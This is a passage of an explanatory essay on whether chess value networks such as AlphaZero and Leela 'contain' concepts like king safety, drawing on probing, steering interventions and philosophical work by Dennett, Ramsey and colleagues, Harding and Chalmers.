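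If the terms interact, the contrast should be large compared with the separate effects and larger than the contrast for random directions. It should also follow a pattern chess players could have predicted, such as a stronger effect of king safety when the attacker's pieces are mobile. For small shifts in a smooth network, halving the strength of both shifts should halve the separate effects and cut the contrast to about a quarter. Rescaling the output might still remove the contrast, unless it is a crossover interaction.

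The third possibility is that the shifts have produced activations unlike any that a real position causes. The contrast might then jump above a certain strength or look much the same for random directions, or the policy head might output nonsense. Adding the same list of numbers to all 64 squares, as Sandmann and colleagues did, carries this risk because danger to a king normally concerns a few squares near it. One safeguard is to take the sizes of both shifts from real positions, so that neither term goes beyond the range the network normally handles, and to make sure the combination is realistic too.

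Work on language models suggests that the choice of layer also matters. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that two directions can work together when each is applied at the layer where it works best alone, and suggests that this is because the directions are nearly at right angles. In a chess network, two directions at right angles would not overlap, but they could still interact, since a later layer can multiply the quantities they represent.

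For the same reason, an additive result at one layer applies only to the computation after that layer. If an earlier layer had computed how mobility increases the danger to a king and stored the result in a third direction, shifting mobility and king safety afterwards would leave that result unchanged. The effects of the two shifts could then add exactly, even though the network's value depends heavily on the combination. Repeating the test at each layer would show where, if anywhere, the terms stop affecting each other.

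## What does it mean to say that a network contains a concept?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett recalls the designer of a chess program criticising a rival program by saying that it thought it should get its queen out early (*Critical Notice of J. Fodor, The Language of Thought*, 1977, reprinted in *Brainstorms* as "A Cure for the Common Code?"). The description was useful because an opponent could count on gaining time by chasing the program's queen with weaker pieces. But nothing in the program's code stated that the queen should come out early, and the habit resulted from rules about other things.

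Shannon's formula can produce the same habit. Suppose each side has advanced its king's pawn two squares, and White can either bring the queen to h5 or develop a knight to f3:

| White's move | White's legal moves | Black's legal moves | Mobility, in centipawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen to h5 | 39 | 26 | +130 |
| Knight to f3 | 27 | 29 | −20 |

Material and pawn structure are the same after both moves, so a program that used this formula and looked one move ahead would rate the queen move 150 centipawns higher, although most strong players would choose the knight move.

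A handcrafted chess engine might have a named variable for mobility, with a weight of 10 centipawns per move, but no variable for early queen moves, which exist only as a pattern in its play. The engine can be said to contain both concepts, but in different senses. The claim that a value network "contains" king safety is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that the network's scores favour positions with a safe king, or that some part of the network encodes how safe the king is. Researchers who probe activations are usually interested in the second meaning, so they need a standard for deciding when a network encodes a concept.

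### Beliefs as separate states

Philosophers debated a similar standard for beliefs when neural networks became popular as models of the mind. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that everyday talk about beliefs assumes "propositional modularity". On this view, each belief is a separate state that has a meaning and can cause thoughts and actions while other beliefs play no part.

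One of their examples is Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Another is Inspector Clouseau, who hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs. He concludes that the butler is lying. We normally assume there is a fact about whether he inferred this from what he knows about the hotel, the train or both.

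Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). They trained another network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra statement. Each weight helped to store many statements, and each answer depended on many weights. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored fact that dogs have fur played a part in a given answer. They argued that people have no beliefs in the everyday sense if human memory works like this, but took no position on whether it does.

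An evaluation term passes this test easily. A programmer can delete mobility from Stockfish 12 and leave the code for material unchanged. The code defines mobility as a bonus for the squares each piece can reach. A programmer can also tell whether mobility contributed to a particular score, because the program skips it when one side is already far ahead. The program also uses mobility to calculate king danger, but a programmer can find both uses in the code.

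Terms can be propositionally modular without being added together. Stockfish's king danger has separate entries for rook and knight checks, even though the program squares their total. A network could likewise represent mobility and king safety separately and then multiply them.

### Separate at another level

Some critics suggested that a network could hold a belief as a pattern of activations on its hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues replied that people keep beliefs they aren't using, whereas an activation pattern disappears with the input that caused it. But the value of an evaluation term doesn't need to persist. Stockfish calculates a position's mobility afresh each time and then discards the number, keeping only the rule for calculating it. So a claim that a network represents the current position's mobility can be true even if Ramsey and colleagues are right about beliefs.

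A more serious weakness in their argument is that a network might store statements separately in a way that is hard to see, much as a computer can scatter a sentence over many memory addresses and still delete it without affecting other sentences. They conceded that discovering such an encoding would seriously undermine their argument, but thought critics had to show that one was likely.

Researchers have since found encodings of this sort for some facts. In the Othello network, Nanda and colleagues changed the encoded owner of a disc by adding a vector to the activations, and the predicted moves changed to match. The vector involves many units, and each unit helps to encode many squares, so a search for one disc in one unit would miss it. A direction in activation space can therefore have its own causal role even when no single unit does. But this result concerns the contents of single squares,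 and nobody seems to have isolated king safety in a chess value network in this way.

A related reply is that beliefs may be real at a higher level of description than units and weights. Frances Egan points out in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that a science can do without medium-sized objects without implying that there are no tables or chairs. Ramsey and colleagues accept that some theories preserve the entities of older ones in this way. Physicists explained temperature as the average kinetic energy of molecules, and nobody concluded that temperature doesn't exist. King safety could similarly be a property of a whole layer's activations.

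This comparison works only if the higher-level description applies to more than one network. Ramsey and colleagues object that networks which store the same fact may share nothing that a theory of units and weights could describe. In chess, there is some evidence of a common feature. McGrath and colleagues repeated their probes on a second AlphaZero training run and found that concepts developed very consistently. This shows that information about the concepts becomes available at similar points in both runs, but not that both networks use it in the same way.

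### Information, use and error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes a more practical standard. A layer's activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. Harding developed these conditions for language models and describes them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete definition.

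A probe that succeeds on new examples is enough to establish information. Testing for use requires an intervention that removes the information and leaves everything else as it was. Let h be the activations, a(h) the activations after the intervention, and g_Z a probe that outputs probabilities for the possible values of property Z. The intervention has to make the probe less certain:

H(g_Z(a(h))) > H(g_Z(h)),

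where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For every other property Y, the probe's predictions should hardly change:

D(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Since nobody knows how the later layers read the information, both conditions have to hold for every plausible probe, not just one.

The output must then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a language model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Removing the information that the subject is singular should move both towards 50%. If the model switched to "was" instead, which is also singular, the change would not show that it had been using the subject's grammatical number.

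Harding accepts that no experiment can control for every other property, so the evidence is a matter of degree. A researcher can check whether the intervention affects the other probes' outputs more than a random change of the same size does. If two properties always change together, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

A researcher can test for misrepresentation by taking a case the system gets wrong, correcting the activations so that probes give the property's true value, and checking whether the output improves. *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses almost the same information condition but doesn't require that error be possible. It argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, so a test for representation needn't mention error.

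The possibility of error is still useful in chess, because without it one can explain away almost any mismatch. Philosophers call this difficulty the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) traces it to Jerry Fodor and describes it as how a state can have a definite content when mistakes can also cause it. If a fox at dusk sometimes triggers the state that normally indicates a dog, one could say that the state misrepresents the fox as a dog, or that it correctly indicates "dog or fox at dusk".

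McGrath and colleagues' probe for Stockfish's total score raises the same problem. Some of its largest errors came in positions where White could capture Black's queen. One could say that AlphaZero's activations misrepresent Stockfish's static score there, or that they correctly represent a different score that includes the coming capture. Teleosemantic theories of content settle such cases by what a state was selected for or has been successfully used for. AlphaZero's training rewarded accurate predictions of game results and never involved Stockfish's score, so on these theories the activations do not misrepresent that score.

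### Concepts, propositions and goals

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes a network's concepts from its propositional attitudes. A proposition, such as "Black's king is unsafe", can be true or false, unlike a concept such as king safety. An attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or giving it a certain probability. Chalmers hopes that researchers will eventually be able to log a system's attitudes over time. In his simple chess example, the log would record the goal of winning, a probability of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 wins, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

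Chalmers defines these attitudes broadly enough to avoid asking whether AI systems have minds. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal. A value network's output resembles an attitude of probability because it estimates the result of the game.

A probe for king safety does not show whether the network treats a safe king as an advantage. If one network's value estimate rose with king safety and another's fell by the same amount, a probe could read king safety equally well from both. Chalmers makes the same point about probing in general. He argues that it works best for belief-like states, where the researcher knows which propositions are true, and does not obviously extend to goals.

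According to Chalmers, many theories of mental content combine information (what causes a state) with use (what the state causes). Probes test for information, and interventions test for use. Chalmers regards Harding's third condition, the possibility of error, as a test that any good theory of content should pass, not as something that determines what a state represents.

### Does the network represent king safety?

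Harding's conditions can be applied one at a time to the claim that a chess network represents king safety. To show that the network meets the information condition, a researcher needs a probe that predicts a king safety score on new positions. This requirement is weak because the board already determines the score.

To show that the network uses king safety, a researcher has to remove that information from the activations and check that probes for material, mobility and game phase still give nearly the same readings. The network's predictions should then get worse mainly in positions where one king is in danger, and hardly at all in endings with only kings and pawns. Steering experiments on Leela don't meet this standard, because they changed its choice of moves without first locating king safety in the activations.

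Changing the board instead of the activations makes it harder to hold other concepts constant. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from attack. Moving the queen to prevent its capture would also change another concept by putting the king in check.

A test for misrepresentation needs a standard of correctness. Stockfish's king safety score is a poor standard because the network may be more accurate when the two differ. A forced checkmate is a better one because a search can prove it. A researcher could collect positions where the network gives White good winning chances even though Black can force mate, change the activations to indicate that White's king is in serious danger, and see whether White's estimated chances fall.

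That fall alone would prove little, because any direction that lowers White's value would improve the estimate in positions chosen because the network overrates White. A good comparison would be positions where White's king is safe and the network overrates White for another reason, such as a Black pawn about to promote. Setting king safety to its correct value should change the estimate little in those positions.

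In Chalmers's terms, "represents king safety" leaves open what kind of state the researcher has found. It could be a record of which squares around the king are under attack, a judgement that the king is unsafe, or a tendency to give such positions a lower value. Stockfish's king safety term combines all three, because it counts the attacks, converts them into a measure of danger and subtracts a penalty. A network could record the attacked squares without producing a single number for danger.

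### Five claims of increasing strength

Researchers could avoid much of this ambiguity by replacing "contains" with more specific claims. The table lists five such claims, the evidence each needs, and a sentence that evidence would justify. The results in the last column are invented.

| Claim about the concept | Evidence needed | A sentence a researcher could defend |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe predicts it on positions outside the fitted set | "A linear probe on layer 10 predicts Stockfish 8's king safety score with an r² of 0.6." |
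| Easier to decode than from the board | The same kind of probe does worse on the input planes and on an untrained network | "Training has made king safety more accessible to a linear probe than it is in the board input." |
| Used | Changing the encoded information changes the output as expected, and more than random changes of the same size do | "When we shift layer 10 towards a less safe king, the network's estimate of winning falls." |
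| Used separately from other concepts | The output still responds when readings for the other concepts stay nearly constant | "The estimate responds to king safety with material, mobility and game phase held nearly fixed." |
| Used with the engine's weighting | Equal changes in Stockfish's terms have equal effects on the output, in many kinds of position | "A pawn's worth of king safety moves the network's log-odds as much as a pawn's worth of material." |

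Simply comparing two probe scores can be a misleading test of whether a concept is easier to decode from a network's layer than from the board. Suppose a probe on the board explains 40% of the variation in king safety and a probe on layer 10 also explains 40%. The layer may still have made some of the relevant information easier to read while losing other parts. *Conditional probing* (2021) checks for this by measuring what a representation adds to a baseline. Here, the researcher would fit a probe to the board and the layer together. If that probe explained 65%, the layer would be providing 25 percentage points that a linear probe can't get from the board alone.

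To count as evidence of a separate encoding of king safety, the probe should also beat one that receives only the network's value output.

A network can also use a concept that is no easier to decode from its layers than from the board. The number of queens, for example, is a simple sum over the input planes, so a linear probe on the board already recovers it perfectly. Yet it has a large effect on who wins. A researcher who tests only concepts that become easier to decode will therefore miss some that the network uses.

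A network that uses concepts separately doesn't necessarily add their effects, because king safety can have its own effect even if the size of that effect depends on mobility. Only the two-way contrast can show whether the effects add.

Only the last claim in the table involves the handcrafted formula's sum. Stockfish expresses all its terms in the same units and adds them, so within one phase of the game a pawn's worth of king safety counts as much as a pawn's worth of material. Suppose adding a pawn's worth of material raises a network's log-odds by 0.40, and a pawn's worth of king safety raises them by 0.15. The network then uses both concepts but weights them differently from Stockfish. If the king safety effect rose to 0.50 in positions with more attacking pieces, no single weight would describe how the network uses king safety.

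Each sentence in the table also specifies what the researcher measured, because "king safety" could mean Stockfish 8's score, the number of attacked squares around the king or a forced checkmate, and a network might use only one of these. McGrath and colleagues note that a probe can't distinguish a concept from something that varies with it. A researcher who probes for Stockfish's score and reports finding "king safety" is therefore claiming more than the evidence supports.

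### When an approximation is enough

Some purposes don't require any of the claims about use. The designer in Dennett's example could predict the rival program's play without knowing how the program produced its early queen moves. An opponent preparing for a game would probably have found "it thinks it should get its queen out early" more useful than the complete code.

On a deflationary view, "the network values king safety" means only that describing the network this way predicts its scores well. Chalmers calls himself an explanatory pluralist and holds that the same behaviour can have several good explanations. An account of every weight and activation may predict a network's output more accurately, but people would struggle to understand it and could miss general patterns that a description in terms of goals and judgements can express.

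A weighted sum of mobility, king safety and a few other terms may be all a chess coach needs. If it comes close to the network's score in the positions a student is likely to meet, it gives the student something to look for during a game. The coach should check how large the errors are in those positions, but doesn't need to know whether any layer calculates king safety. Similarly, the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts learned from example positions, not from the network's activations.

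On the deflationary view, a claim that a network contains a concept is only as good as its predictions, so it can fail on different kinds of positions. A description that predicts the network's scores well in grandmaster games may predict them poorly in chess puzzles, where sacrifices are common and an exposed king often decides the game. Two descriptions can also predict ordinary play equally well but make different predictions about what would happen if someone altered the network. An engineer correcting a network that underestimates attacks on the king has to choose which activations or weights to change, and a good approximation of the scores is not enough to make that choice.
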